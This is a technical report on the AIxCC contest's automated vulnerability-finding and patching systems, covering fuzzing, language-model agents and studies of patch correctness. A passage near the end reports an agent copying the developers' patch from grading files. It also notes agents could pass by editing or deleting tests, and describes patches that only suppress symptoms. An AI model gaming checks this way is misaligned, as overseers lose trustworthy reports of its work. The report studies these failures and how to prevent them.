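Atlantis, RoboDuck and Shellphish's system each split the writing of a proof between two agents. One looked for an input that made the program reach the suspicious code, and the other changed that input to trigger the fault.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the division with a semifinal flaw planted in Jenkins, a server for building and testing software. The flaw is a back door that runs a command supplied by the attacker. To reach it, a web request must include a header called "x-evil-backdoor", and the SHA-256 hash of the header's value must match the hash of the phrase "breakin the law". SHA-256 is designed to be practically impossible to reverse, so neither random mutation nor a constraint solver can recover the phrase from the hash. But the phrase is in the source code, so a model that reads the code can copy it into the header. Triggering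 the fault is a separate problem, because the command must be "jazze", which Jazzer's detector treats as evidence of an attack.

The division also made it easier for fuzzers and models to use each other's results. Atlantis saved every input that reached a security-sensitive Java operation, including those found by fuzzers, as a starting point for the agents that tried to trigger a fault there. Three teams passed information from fuzzers to models, and five passed inputs from models to fuzzers. A model's failed proof of a bug often still came close to the suspicious code, so it made a good seed. Theori's fuzzers sometimes crashed the program using one of these seeds before the model did.

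### How much could plain fuzzing find?

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran a parallel fuzzer without a language model on every harness known to reach a planted flaw. Each harness got 16 processor cores for up to six hours, with the settings from the final. They ran the experiment three times, using 8,906 processor-hours in total, and the fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws in at least one run.

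| | Planted flaws | Found by plain fuzzing | Missed by fuzzing but found by a finalist | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |

Language models could add little to the fuzzing of C programs because the organisers had deliberately made most of the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and the proxy program shadowsocks easy to find. They did this to test patching and the ability to tell similar crashes apart. Java programs were harder to fuzz because their inputs had to follow stricter formats, such as XML, and the default seeds were worse. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which slows a fuzzer down.

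Six finalists each found between 7 and 16 of the flaws that the fuzzer missed, and together they found 22. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where a model could read the proposed change and write an input aimed at it. A list of changed lines is much less useful to an ordinary fuzzer.

Language models probably account for most of the finalists' advantage. Some of it could have come from other improvements, such as Atlantis's custom fuzzers or the seeds Theori had collected before the contest. But Buttercup and Fuzzing Brain's system had neither, and both still found several flaws that the plain fuzzer missed.

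The experiment favored the fuzzer by giving it the right harness and dedicated processors, but more time or better seeds might have raised its total. The finalists also missed flaws that the fuzzer could find. One was an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d that only a particular sanitizer detects, and only Buttercup handled it correctly. Another, in systemd, caused a crash only the second time the program processed the same input, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid proofs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably combined plain fuzzing with a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three.

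### A slash in disguise

One of the flaws the fuzzer missed was in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for reading archives such as ZIP files. It involved a check on file paths and URL encoding, in which a percent sign and two digits stand for a character.

In a simplified version, a program unpacks files into one folder and must not write anywhere else. It rejects any filename that contains "../", which means "go up one folder", and then decodes the name. The name "..%2fsecret" passes the check, but decoding turns "%2f" into a slash, and the resulting name, "../secret", is outside the folder. The fix is to decode the name before checking it.

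A fuzzer keeps the first input with a percent sign followed by two valid digits, because that input takes a new path through the decoder. But "%2f" follows the same path as "%41", the code for the letter A, and adding two dots in front doesn't change the path either. The fuzzer still has to get four bytes right at once: the two dots, the 2 and the f (or F). Random bytes would do this about once in 2 billion tries, which would take about 25 days at a thousand runs a second.

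A model that reads the check and the decoder can write the name immediately, partly because this is a well-known trick for attacking websites. A fuzzer could also find the name quickly if its dictionary included "..%2f", so the model only needs to supply that five-character string here.

### What still defeated the finalists

The plain fuzzer and all the finalists missed two flaws in curl, a program for transferring data over networks. To reach either flaw, an input had to pass through a series of transformations. One series used bit shifts and XOR, an operation that combines two strings of bits, and the other used the cipher AES and the text encoding Base64. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to small errors that accumulate. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time gets the whole sequence right only 35% of the time. Constraint solvers can usually handle XOR and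 shifts, but Atlantis, the only finalist with a hybrid fuzzer, still missed the flaw that involved them.

The failures in Java had more to do with fuzzing. One harness for the PDF library PDFBox could reach six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. Once a fuzzer had found an easy flaw, it kept triggering that flaw and never reached the code beyond it. A temporary patch would have let the fuzzer get past the flaw, but no team's system tried this.

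Atlantis and 42-b3yond-6ug's system also used directed fuzzing, which favours inputs whose paths come close to a chosen piece of code, such as the change in a delta scan. In Team Atlanta's own tests, its directed fuzzer found crashes faster than AFL++, a successor to AFL, on 7 of 11 practice targets. On one of them, it succeeded in four runs out of five while AFL++ always failed. In the final, however, every delta-scan flaw that either system found was also found by at least one system without directed fuzzing. Models that read the change may have done the same job better. The two methods can also be combined. *SeedSmith* (2026) uses a model to write seeds for directed fuzzers, and reports that the fuzzers then expose crashes much faster than with ordinary seeds.

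The contest results can't show how much each technique contributed. Finding out would take an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time and measures how much worse the system performs. Zhang and colleagues decided that moving seven large and very different systems onto one platform to do this would cost too much.

### Ablations since the contest

Fuzzing Brain's developers have since done an ablation of their new system. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the 40 C flaws from the final. The system's models flag suspicious points in the code, check them and write inputs for them. One fuzzer runs in the background, and another runs the models' inputs and mutates the ones that fail.

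| Version | C flaws found, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 36 |
| Without the background fuzzer | 35 |
| Without the model that checks suspects | 30 |
| Without dividing the code by feature | 29 |
| Without tools that show what the program did when it ran | 28 |
| Without the fuzzer aimed at suspects | 19 |

Without the background fuzzer, the system found only one fewer flaw, but the average time per successful delta scan doubled from 12 minutes to 24. Plain fuzzing had found 30 of the same 40 flaws on its own, so fuzzing and the model-led route mostly lead to the same flaws in C, and the background fuzzer's main contribution here is speed. The drop to 19 without the fuzzer aimed at suspects is harder to interpret, because that fuzzer also tests the models' proofs, and removing it disables most of the model-led route as well.

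The complete system found both of the curl flaws that every finalist had missed, for $111 and $130. One flaw involved AES encryption, so the agent found the key in the source code and implemented the encryption itself. It needed 108 attempts, with a breakthrough after about 50, when it began to see which functions each attempt had reached. This supports Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that tools for checking each step would help with such flaws.

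These results probably overstate how well the system as a whole performs. Sheng and colleagues specified the harness and sanitizer for each flaw, used newer models than the finalists had, and could learn from the flaws their first version had missed. They also tested the system only on C, although models had helped most in Java.

*Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on 39 known flaws from AIxCC challenges. Each system used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had four hours and up to $100 of model use per challenge. The paper's own system, also called Code-Augur, reproduced 33 of the flaws, the general coding agent Claude Code reproduced 32, and Atlantis reproduced 25. Each system had only 12 processor cores, a handicap for Atlantis, which was built to run large numbers of fuzzers.

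Code-Augur also found 26 flaws that weren't on the list, for a total of 59. Its model found 29 of the 59 by reading the code, ordinary fuzzing found nine, and a new way of combining the two found the other 21. When the model classifies a piece of code as safe, it adds the assumption it relied on to the program as a check, and a fuzzer then tries to make the check fail. As with Mayhem's figures in 2016, each flaw is counted only under the technique that finally exposed it.

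Luo and colleagues explain the method with a planted flaw in Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats. A model reading the code is likely to infer that two descriptions of a pixel always have the same number of colour channels, because one function appears to check this. But the function accepts a wildcard format without counting the channels, so one description can have 13 channels and the other only one. The error occurs only much later, when the program reads 13 values from a space of four bytes. A fuzzer working alone would have to reach that read to detect the flaw, but if the model has added a check that the two channel counts match, the fuzzer only has to make them differ.

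## How far can proofs and patches be checked?

Anyone can check a PoV by running the program on the crashing input, whether that input came from a fuzzer, a model or both, because a single failure proves that the program can fail. Patches are harder to check, because a team that submits one claims that no input can trigger the flaw any longer and that every legitimate input still gives the right result. Running the program can disprove that claim but can't prove it, because there are too many inputs to try. A function that reads just eight bytes has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than half a million years.

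People also rarely write down in full what software should do. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that neither programs nor formal specifications ever capture exactly what people want from software. A project's own tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test.

### What a crash leaves open

A crash confirms a flaw, but a flaw can still exist if the program doesn't crash. Some flaws appear only after repeated runs, so the AIxCC organisers ran an input 100 times by default, according to Zhang and colleagues.

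A valid PoV doesn't show how serious the flaw is. In AIxCC, an input that made a program read one byte too many earned the same two points as one that could let an attacker take over the computer. A valid PoV also doesn't show that an attacker could reach the flaw in real use. A harness passes bytes directly to one function, but in the complete program another function might reject those bytes first, or the feature might be off by default. A PoV for one flaw is also no evidence that the surrounding code is sound. The organisers planted five overflows in a single function of the proxy program shadowsocks, and an input that triggers one of them might not trigger the other four.

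The crash may also happen far from the mistake that caused it. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which another part of mruby executes. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list, but in one kind of assignment it used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part that executes the instructions then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it shouldn't have.

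The sanitizer reported the crash in the part of mruby that executes code, and an AI agent added a check there that the value was a list. This stopped the PoV, but a similar assignment to a different type of object still caused the bad read because it went through a routine the agent had not changed. Worse, if the first argument was a list, the program passed the new check and silently continued with the wrong arguments. The mruby developers had instead corrected the threshold in the compiler.

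### The patch loop

All seven finalists' systems produced patches in roughly the same way:

1. **Root-cause analysis.** An agent works out which mistake led to the crash. Four systems made this a separate step, and three of those compared several PoVs for the same flaw.
2. **Generation.** A model searches the code and writes a patch, using the crash report.
3. **Build.** The system compiles the patched program.
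4. **Replay.** It runs the PoV again. Most systems used only some of their PoVs while revising a patch, to save time, and more of them before submitting it.
5. **Project tests.** It runs the project's own tests, a step that only 42-b3yond-6ug's system skipped.
6. **Optional checks.** Shellphish's and Fuzzing Brain's systems fuzzed the patched program for a short time. Both also had a model review patches, as did Atlantis, although Fuzzing Brain's did so only for patches without a PoV.

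If a patch failed, the model received the error and tried again.

*PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes the patching system inside Atlantis, calls a patch "plausible" if it compiles, stops the PoV and passes the tests. The developers aimed mainly for plausible patches because they knew of no practical way to check automatically that a patch to a large program was correct. When several agents worked on the same flaw, PatchIsland accepted the first plausible patch. Some of the fastest agents tended to delete the faulty function or make it return early, which is enough to pass when a project has few tests. The developers therefore gave the agents a fixed ranking, based on how often their patches had proved correct during development, and had the better ones try first.

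PatchIsland also used patches to sort crashes. After each new patch, it reran crashing inputs and assumed that those that no longer caused a crash had the same cause. The developers acknowledge that this could produce one large patch for several unrelated flaws. In the final, PatchIsland patched 31 of 43 vulnerabilities, more than any other team's system. Its patch for a zero-day in PDFBox was identical to the fix the project's maintainer later adopted.

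The organisers reviewed the submitted patches by hand after the round. In the CGC, DARPA had instead used consensus evaluation, in which rival machines examined each other's patches.

### What reviewers found

To find out how many plausible patches are wrong, Zhang and colleagues gave two tools the 63 planted flaws from the final, each with a working PoV and a crash report. The tools were the coding agent Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Atlantis that searches the code and writes a patch. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the finalists could have used. Experts then read every patch that had passed the build, the replay and the project's tests.

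Of the 53 such patches Claude Code produced, 20 (38%) were wrong, as were 26 (46%) of MultiRetrieval's 57. Claude Code's model use cost about $120, and a person took a week to review its patches.

The more accurate finalists did better. About 16% of Atlantis's patches in the final were wrong, and 21% of Buttercup's. This comparison probably makes them look better than they are, because they submitted patches only for flaws they had found and could hold back doubtful ones. Shellphish's system submitted no wrong patches, perhaps because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. But it also filtered its patches strictly and tried to patch fewer flaws.

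The reviewers found several kinds of error:

- **Suppressing the symptom.** Some flaws in PDFBox made the program loop forever. Agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions, which ended the hang without correcting the condition that should have ended the loop.
- **Fixing part of the flaw.** XML documents can tell a program to open other files, which an attacker can exploit. For a flaw of this kind in PDFBox, a patch turned on some of the XML parser's protections but omitted a critical one.
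- **Changing the program's behaviour.** In the image library libavif, converting a pixel's colour involves its neighbours. One patch stopped a crash but mishandled the neighbouring pixels, so images came out with the wrong colours at their edges.
- **Adding a new bug.** A patch to systemd removed an instruction that freed memory. This avoided the crash, but the program now leaked memory.

The projects' own tests caught none of these errors.

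### Patches without a PoV

The systems from Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse sometimes tried to patch suspected flaws that they hadn't proved. This can fix flaws that are obvious from reading the code but hard to trigger, which a system that requires a PoV would leave unpatched. But without a PoV, there is no input to replay against the patched program. The remaining checks are whether the program builds and whether it passes the project's tests. The unpatched program normally does both, so a patch that changed nothing would pass too.

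All three teams limited these patches because wrong ones reduced their accuracy. They capped the number per challenge and held the patches back until later in the task. Theori's system also submitted them only after its patches for proved flaws had a record of success. The final offers little evidence of how reliable they were, because only three bundles linked a patch to a static-analysis warning with no PoV. One of the three was correct, compared with 79 of the 85 bundles that linked a patch to a PoV.

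More encouragingly, three systems patched overflows in Shadowsocks for which they had no PoV, although two of them normally required one. The same mistake appeared in several places in one long function, and a model repairing one instance could recognise and repair the others.

Even a valid PoV may give a model little help in writing a patch. Seven of the Java flaws were not patched by any finalist, or by Claude Code or MultiRetrieval, and four of those seven were infinite loops. Patching systems rely heavily on information about where a program went wrong. A sanitizer report usually points to a line of code, but a hang provides far less of this information.

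### Better models and harder tests

Language models have improved since the final. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a test of ten combinations of coding agent and model on the same 63 flaws, using the versions available in February 2026. The team reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combinations patched about 45 flaws correctly, up from Claude Code's 33 the year before. About 20% of their plausible patches were wrong, down from 38%.

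These figures imply about 56 plausible patches, only three more than in 2025, although the number of correct ones rose by 12. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from replacing wrong patches that passed the automatic checks with correct ones, which the automatic results alone would not have shown.

The reviewers sorted the 145 wrong patches by type of error, sometimes counting one patch under several types. The most common error was changing what the program did, which happened in 55 patches. Thirty-eight patches treated a symptom rather than the cause, 28 added a check that was too weak, and 15 used a function or data type unsuited to the job. In Wireshark, for example, many agents relied on a packet's stated length to decide how much memory was safe to use, but an attacker who sends the packet can state any length. The reviewers disagreed about four patches, so careful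 human readers don't always reach a definite answer.

Team Atlanta also asked a model to choose among plausible patches from several agents without telling it which were correct. Its choices matched or beat the best single agent overall, and three candidates were usually enough. Comparing two different patches can reveal that one only blocks the crash.

Other researchers have tried to automate more of the review. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests developers added when they fixed each bug. One bug was in range(), a function in the programming language PHP that produces a list of numbers or letters. Calling it with a number and an empty list crashed the program. A patch that rejects any mixture of types stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests, but it fails the developers'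 new test because it also rejects a number paired with the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept.

Patches from Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the study, stopped the crash for 90.2% of the bugs but passed the developers' new tests for only 60.7%. Patches from all three models passed the older tests about 95% of the time or more, so those tests hardly distinguished between the models. Some of the new tests may be too narrow and fail a good patch that the developers hadn't anticipated.

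Shen and colleagues built a more demanding check for C and C++ programs. They used fuzzing to find other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and required a patch to stop those crashes too. They also ran harmless inputs through the patched program and compared its output with that of a correctly repaired version. Meta's benchmark AutoPatchBench (2025) had already combined fuzzing with a similar comparison, but it compared the internal states of functions. Shen and colleagues compared only the final output because two correct programs can produce the same output through different internal states.

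On average, the 11 tested systems stopped the original crash in 83.1% of 213 tasks but passed every check in only 45.3%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, did best. It stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks, stopped the related crashes in 81.7%, and passed every check in 59.2%. Raising its budget from $5 to $15 per task added only about two percentage points, and raising it to $25 added nothing more.

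The table gives the best result from each study that reports how many seemingly successful patches were wrong.

| Study | Flaws | Wrong, among patches that seemed to work | How the study identified wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 63 from the AIxCC final | 38% | Expert review |
| Team Atlanta | The same 63 | About 20% | Expert review |
| Le and colleagues | 112 past bugs | 33% | Tests written by the projects' developers |
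| Shen and colleagues | 213 adapted from past bugs | 39% | Related crashes, output comparison and project tests |

The percentages are not directly comparable. The two AIxCC studies counted a patch as seeming to work only if it stopped the original crash and passed the project's existing tests, while the other two required only that it stop the crash. Shen and colleagues also chose flaws whose causes lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, for which a check added at the crash site was least likely to be a real repair. Their 39% is therefore probably too high for ordinary flaws. However, the last three figures come from models much newer than the finalists', and at least a fifth of the patches that seemed to work were still wrong.

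### The FLAWED study

The most pessimistic results come from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in software that included Chrome and the Linux kernel, choosing flaws whose real fixes involved several files, functions or paths through the code. The models worked in three modes: writing a patch in one shot, revising it with the help of an automatic validator, and exploring freely. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it.

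1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for 6,080 patches:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

These averages pool the three modes, so they don't show how much the validator helped. The share of clean fixes was 31% when the prompt contained only correct information and 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the fix. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, the models often neutralised certain characters in the attacker's text but kept the unsafe component that interpreted it. A different input might still have reached that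 component.

All six flaws became public between March and May 2026. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet says the team wanted flaws too recent for the models to have seen the fixes in training. The concern was reasonable, since Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an older public benchmark were nearly the same as the developers' original fixes, though some short repairs may have only one natural form. 1Password also excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

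The study drew strong criticism. Wheeler (2026) summarises a review by Trail of Bits in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*. The review found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and that the models used only their default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) as blocking the exploit supplied with the flaw. The company had a stake in the dispute because it was a partner in an OpenAI project whose patches the FLAWED paper criticises.

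The 86% and 26% figures are compatible because they measure different things. Blocking the supplied exploit corresponds to the replay step of the patch loop, whereas 1Password asked whether a patch closed every known route to the flaw and changed nothing else. But the stricter judgement was uncertain, since it came mainly from models. The model that wrote each patch and its rival both graded it, and the study averaged the two grades.

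flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* objects that the study has no human baseline, and that in the two cases where the paper does examine human fixes, the first fix was also defective. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out arithmetic errors and a claim that there was "very little prior work", although AutoPatchBench was more than a year old.

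The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a well-equipped agent repairs a typical flaw. But misleading prompts can't fully explain the low success rate, because the rate was only 31% with carefully checked information. Bans on testing may have caused some of the remaining failures, and the difficulty of the six flaws probably caused many. Anthropic told 1Password that people now generate patches faster than they can verify them. It recommended verifying patches by running code instead of just reading it, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now.

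### How much distrust is affordable?

An unreliable model is still usable if its output can be checked reliably. The harness runs every input the model proposes, so wrong guesses waste only computing time, and operators don't need to understand the model or trust it.

A proof or patch can be checked reliably only if the agent that produced it can't interfere with the check. In an early version of the test system built by Le and colleagues, an agent found the developers' patch in the grading files and submitted a copy. Some other benchmarks run a project's tests from the folder the agent edits, so an agent could pass by changing or deleting a test. Engineers can prevent both problems by keeping the answers where the agent can't read them and restoring the original tests before grading.

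Checking all of a program's behaviour is harder. Replaying PoVs covers only known attacks, and project tests cover only what developers thought to test. Shen and colleagues also compared the patched program's output with that of a correctly repaired version. Eighteen Codex patches failed only this comparison, and a manual review confirmed that none had fixed the flaw. But when a system finds a new flaw, no correctly repaired version exists. The system could compare the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, but it couldn't always tell an error from a change that the repair was supposed to make. Even with the correct version available, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the cause unfixed.

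A CRS can therefore use an untrusted model to search for flaws, as long as it runs every input the model proposes. A maintainer who installs the model's patches without reading them is trusting the model for any behavior the tests don't cover. At the error rate of the best agents in Team Atlanta's review, about ten of every fifty plausible patches installed this way would be wrong.

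## How much freedom did the finalists give their language models?

The AIxCC finalists could only partly check their models' work, and they disagreed about how much a model should decide. 42-b3yond-6ug mainly used models to help its fuzzers and to write patches, while Theori wanted them to do almost everything. But in all seven systems, code that people had written beforehand moved each flaw from discovery to proof, patch and submission, and models made choices within those stages.

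### The seven designs

Trail of Bits built Buttercup by splitting the contest into smaller problems and choosing a technique for each. Fuzzers looked for crashes, models wrote inputs for the fuzzers, and four agents handled patching. Zhang and colleagues describe a sequence in which the first agent worked out the cause of a crash, the second chose a repair strategy, the third wrote the patch, and the fourth examined failures and suggested corrections. Trail of Bits counts seven patching agents in *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), probably because it treats some smaller roles as separate agents. The company avoided high-end reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because it believed mid-range models were good enough if engineers divided the problem well.

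Theori organised RoboDuck around bug candidates, which are descriptions of suspected flaws. Each stage filtered, proved, patched or otherwise processed a candidate, and agents did most of the work within a stage. An agent could also call another agent as a tool. For example, the patching agent could send a question about the code to an agent that only answered such questions.

Team Atlanta added to Atlantis any technique that found or fixed something the others missed. Atlantis's three bug-finding systems shared as little as possible, so that a fault in one would not stop the others. Its eight patchers ranged from workflows with a largely fixed order to agents that chose how to search the code, and included two existing general-purpose coding agents, Aider and SWE-agent. Team Atlanta distinguishes three ways Atlantis used models. In the first, a model filled a gap in a conventional tool,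 and in the second, it offered hints that the tool could work without. A model chose its own route through a codebase only in the third, "LLM-driven" way.

Fuzzing Brain's system, FuzzingBrain, had 23 separate strategies, ten for writing proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) and 13 for writing patches. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes each strategy as a Python program that ran on its own. A central coordinator divided the work among about 100 virtual machines, which ran many strategies in parallel, so no model had to choose the best one. Under fixed rules, patching began once a PoV existed, and the system tried to patch a flaw without a PoV only after half the time had passed.

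The FuzzingBrain rules that Sheng and colleagues describe are ordinary code, although Trail of Bits had guessed from interviews, before the results came out, that the system also used models for "strategic decision-making". According to Zhang and colleagues, models wrote more than 90% of that code before the contest, with people directing them.

Shellphish's system, Artiphishell, had 53 components, which the team's own platform started as needed. One of its two patchers was an agent that could explore the code freely. The other used program analysis to find the likely cause of the bug and then made a single request to a model.

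42-b3yond-6ug preferred simple, stable technology for its system, BugBuster. Models wrote seeds for the fuzzers, and a single patching agent ran with 16 combinations of settings and background information. The team gave a model more responsibility for assessing SARIF warnings. BugBuster relied on the model's judgement first and searched for matching PoVs only as a fallback. It classified ten of the 13 warnings correctly.

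Lacrosse's team updated a CRS that was almost ten years old. A Lisp program assigned fuzzing, analysis and patching tasks. If a cheap model failed to write a patch, the system tried a more expensive one. Trail of Bits reports that Lacrosse ran 300 to 500 "fuzzing agents", but these were fuzzers and were no more autonomous than AFL was in 2016.

### One bug in two systems

During a practice round, RoboDuck found a flaw in SQLite, a database engine used by the major web browsers and phone operating systems. An extension for ZIP files could write past the end of a 65,656-byte block of memory. The organisers had not planted the flaw, and SQLite's developers fixed it in August 2025. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) traces the flaw through the system's logs.

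| What happened in RoboDuck | What chose the next step |
|---|---|
| The system produced a low-confidence report of an overflow | Code, which sent the report for scoring |
| A model scored the report | Code, which passed high-scoring reports to an agent |
| The agent read the source, confirmed the flaw and described how to trigger it | The model while reading, then code |
| Three agents tried to write a PoV while another wrote a patch | The models, each within its own task |
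| An input containing about 64,000 letter As crashed SQLite | Code, which stopped the other two PoV agents |
| The system tested the patch against the new PoV, and the patch failed | Code, which restarted the patching |
| The patching agent tried again, using the PoV as a test | The model |

Buttercup would have handled the same flaw differently. The next table shows how, based on the general design described in Trail of Bits' announcement and its slides for *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025). This assumes that Buttercup would have found the flaw, which is uncertain. Theori thinks fuzzing would have been very unlikely to find it unless it targeted this kind of mistake.

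| What would happen in Buttercup | What would choose the next step |
|---|---|
| The system builds SQLite with sanitizers and starts the fuzzers | Code |
| A model explores the source, tests ideas about possible flaws and writes inputs | The model, within this task |
| A model's input, or a fuzzer's mutation of one, crashes SQLite | Code |
| The system groups similar crashes and sends one from each group for patching | Code |
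| The agents find the cause, choose a strategy and write a patch, in that order | Code |
| The system builds the patched program, replays the PoV and runs the tests | Code if the patch passes, a model if it fails |

The last row is the main exception to Buttercup's fixed order of patching. Buttercup's designers describe the flow of data between agents as "(mostly) deterministic", but they let models decide how to recover from errors. That makes sense, because it's hard to list in advance every way a patch can fail. A compiler error might need a one-word correction, while a failed test might mean the whole repair strategy was wrong.

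RoboDuck's path was also mostly fixed. The larger difference was in what an agent could do before returning its result. Theori describes an example from FreeRDP, a remote desktop program. Infer had reported a possible integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it) but gave little more than a line number.

The agent first asked a second agent to explain the flaw and identify which harness could reach it. It judged that building a complete message by hand would be complicated, so it looked for an existing test case to modify. When it found none, it sent a minimal message to see what would happen. A debugging agent reported that FreeRDP had rejected the message early because an identifier was badly encoded, and explained how to correct it. When some of its other questions went unanswered, the agent usually rephrased them more simply. After 40 minutes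 and about $4.25 of model use, it had a working PoV. Theori's fuzzing, on many processor cores for many hours, had never found this flaw.

### Freedom within a step and over the whole run

No programmer had written down that sequence of actions. The model that wrote PoVs for RoboDuck could use any of its tools in any order, so this part of RoboDuck was an agent by the test of who chooses the next step. But the agent could not decide to look for a better target or submit its own proof. Ordinary code gave it the flaw and handled the result.

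Code could also decide when an agent had finished. In another practice challenge, a RoboDuck agent triggered a backdoor in FreeRDP, which printed about 60 kilobytes of text as it crashed. The system withheld the text from the agent because it was too long, and returned a message to try another approach. The same code had already detected the crash, saved the input and stopped the agent, so the agent never received confirmation that it had succeeded.

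The next table applies the five questions to all seven finalists and to two machines from 2016. DARPA set the main objective for every system, so the second column gives the source of the individual targets.

| System | What supplies the targets? | What chooses the next step? | Which actions are possible? | How long do plans and memory last? | What ends the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (2016) | Fuzzing and symbolic execution | Code | Fuzz, solve, exploit, patch | Inputs and crashes, while a program is in play | Contest rules and coded limits |
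| Mechanical Phish (2016) | Fuzzing and symbolic execution | Code | Fuzz, solve, exploit, patch | Inputs and crashes, while a program is in play | Contest rules and coded limits |
| Atlantis | Fuzzers, static analysis and models | Code between modules; inside them, anything from code to a free agent | Search code, debug, write inputs and patches; two patchers are general coding agents | Shared inputs and crashes for a challenge; a model's plan for one attempt | First plausible patch, or a time limit |
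| Buttercup | Fuzzers, helped by models | Code, except inside some model tasks and after failed patches | Look up code, write inputs and patches | Shared inputs and crashes for a challenge; a patching plan for one flaw | Passing the checks, or the deadline |
| RoboDuck | Models, Infer and fuzzers, with a filter | Code between stages, models inside them | Look up code, debug, write inputs and patches, call other agents | Bug candidates for a challenge; an agent's plan for one task | A crash, a passing patch, the agent's own decision, or a limit |
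| FuzzingBrain | Models and fuzzers | Code starts each strategy; a model revises its attempts | Look up code, write inputs and patches | Failed inputs for ten minutes; a plan for one strategy | Success, a cap on submissions, or the deadline |
| Artiphishell | Fuzzers, static analysis and models | Code between components, models inside some | Search code, debug, write grammars, inputs and patches | Crashes and all candidate patches for a challenge | Passing the checks, or the deadline |
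| BugBuster | Fuzzers | Code, with a model inside the patcher | Write seeds and patches, judge warnings | Failed patches, for use in later attempts | Passing the checks, or the deadline |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzers and votes among models | The Lisp program, with models inside some tasks | Write seeds, analyse flaws, write patches | The task distributor's records; failed patches inform later analysis | Passing the checks, or the deadline |

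Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, call the 2016 systems "rigid, highly engineered analysis pipelines". The 2025 finalists were still bounded pipelines at the top level, but each had at least one step in which a model could direct its own search of the project's code. RoboDuck and Atlantis had the most such steps, though neither came close to letting a model set its own goals for the whole round.

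### The case for agents and the case for decomposition

Theori chose an "LLM-first" approach partly because the team found it the most exciting way to build a system. Agents were also already doing well on security tasks when DARPA announced the contest in 2023, and the team expected to benefit "for free" as models improved. It was still open to older methods. Some of its members had worked on Mayhem, and RoboDuck kept fuzzing as a backup.

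Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) argues that language models suit tasks that have no efficient algorithm but that people can do reliably with intuition and reasoning. An agent is especially useful when the right plan depends on the case, as it did with the FreeRDP overflow. Theori compares such a task to a maze where most paths are dead ends and every turn may take the agent off course. The developer's job is to make the maze easier, most effectively by breaking it into smaller ones.

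Splitting a task into parts and checking each one can make success much more likely. If a task takes 40 turns and each turn has a 5% chance of ruining the attempt, one attempt succeeds 13% of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeds 34% of the time. If the system instead splits the task into four parts of ten turns, checks each part, and tries it up to three times, each part succeeds 94% of the time and the whole task 77% of the time. The split task and the three full attempts both use at most 120 turns. Without the checks, splitting the task makes no difference, because an error in the first part still ruins the rest. RoboDuck's separate tests of its input encoders were one such check.

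Theori also limited its agents' tools. Most of the agents could in principle have worked with just a command line and permission to write files, but a search of the Linux source code for the word "main" might then return nine megabytes of text, more than the model could take in. So Theori gave its source-reading agent one tool for showing a definition, another for finding references to a name, and a third for reading about 50 lines around a given point. If a search produced too many results, the tool returned an error with an instruction to narrow the search.

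Other controls depended on what the agent was doing. After an agent failed several times to write a PoV, the system prompted it to suggest three possible reasons and test each with a debugger. Some models kept working after they seemed to have enough information, so code inserted a message telling them to stop. Even with these limits, Zhang and colleagues call RoboDuck's architecture the most agentic of the seven.

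In the Open Source Security Foundation podcast *Buttercup's Hybrid Approach* (2026), Michael Brown, who led Buttercup's design, argues for dividing the work into smaller problems. The team identified five or six things it had to do well and asked which technique worked best for each. It gave models small problems with plenty of context, and tools checked their output before the next stage used it. In Brown's view, finding every vulnerability in a program, proving it and fixing it without a mistake was "way too much to ask" of a model.

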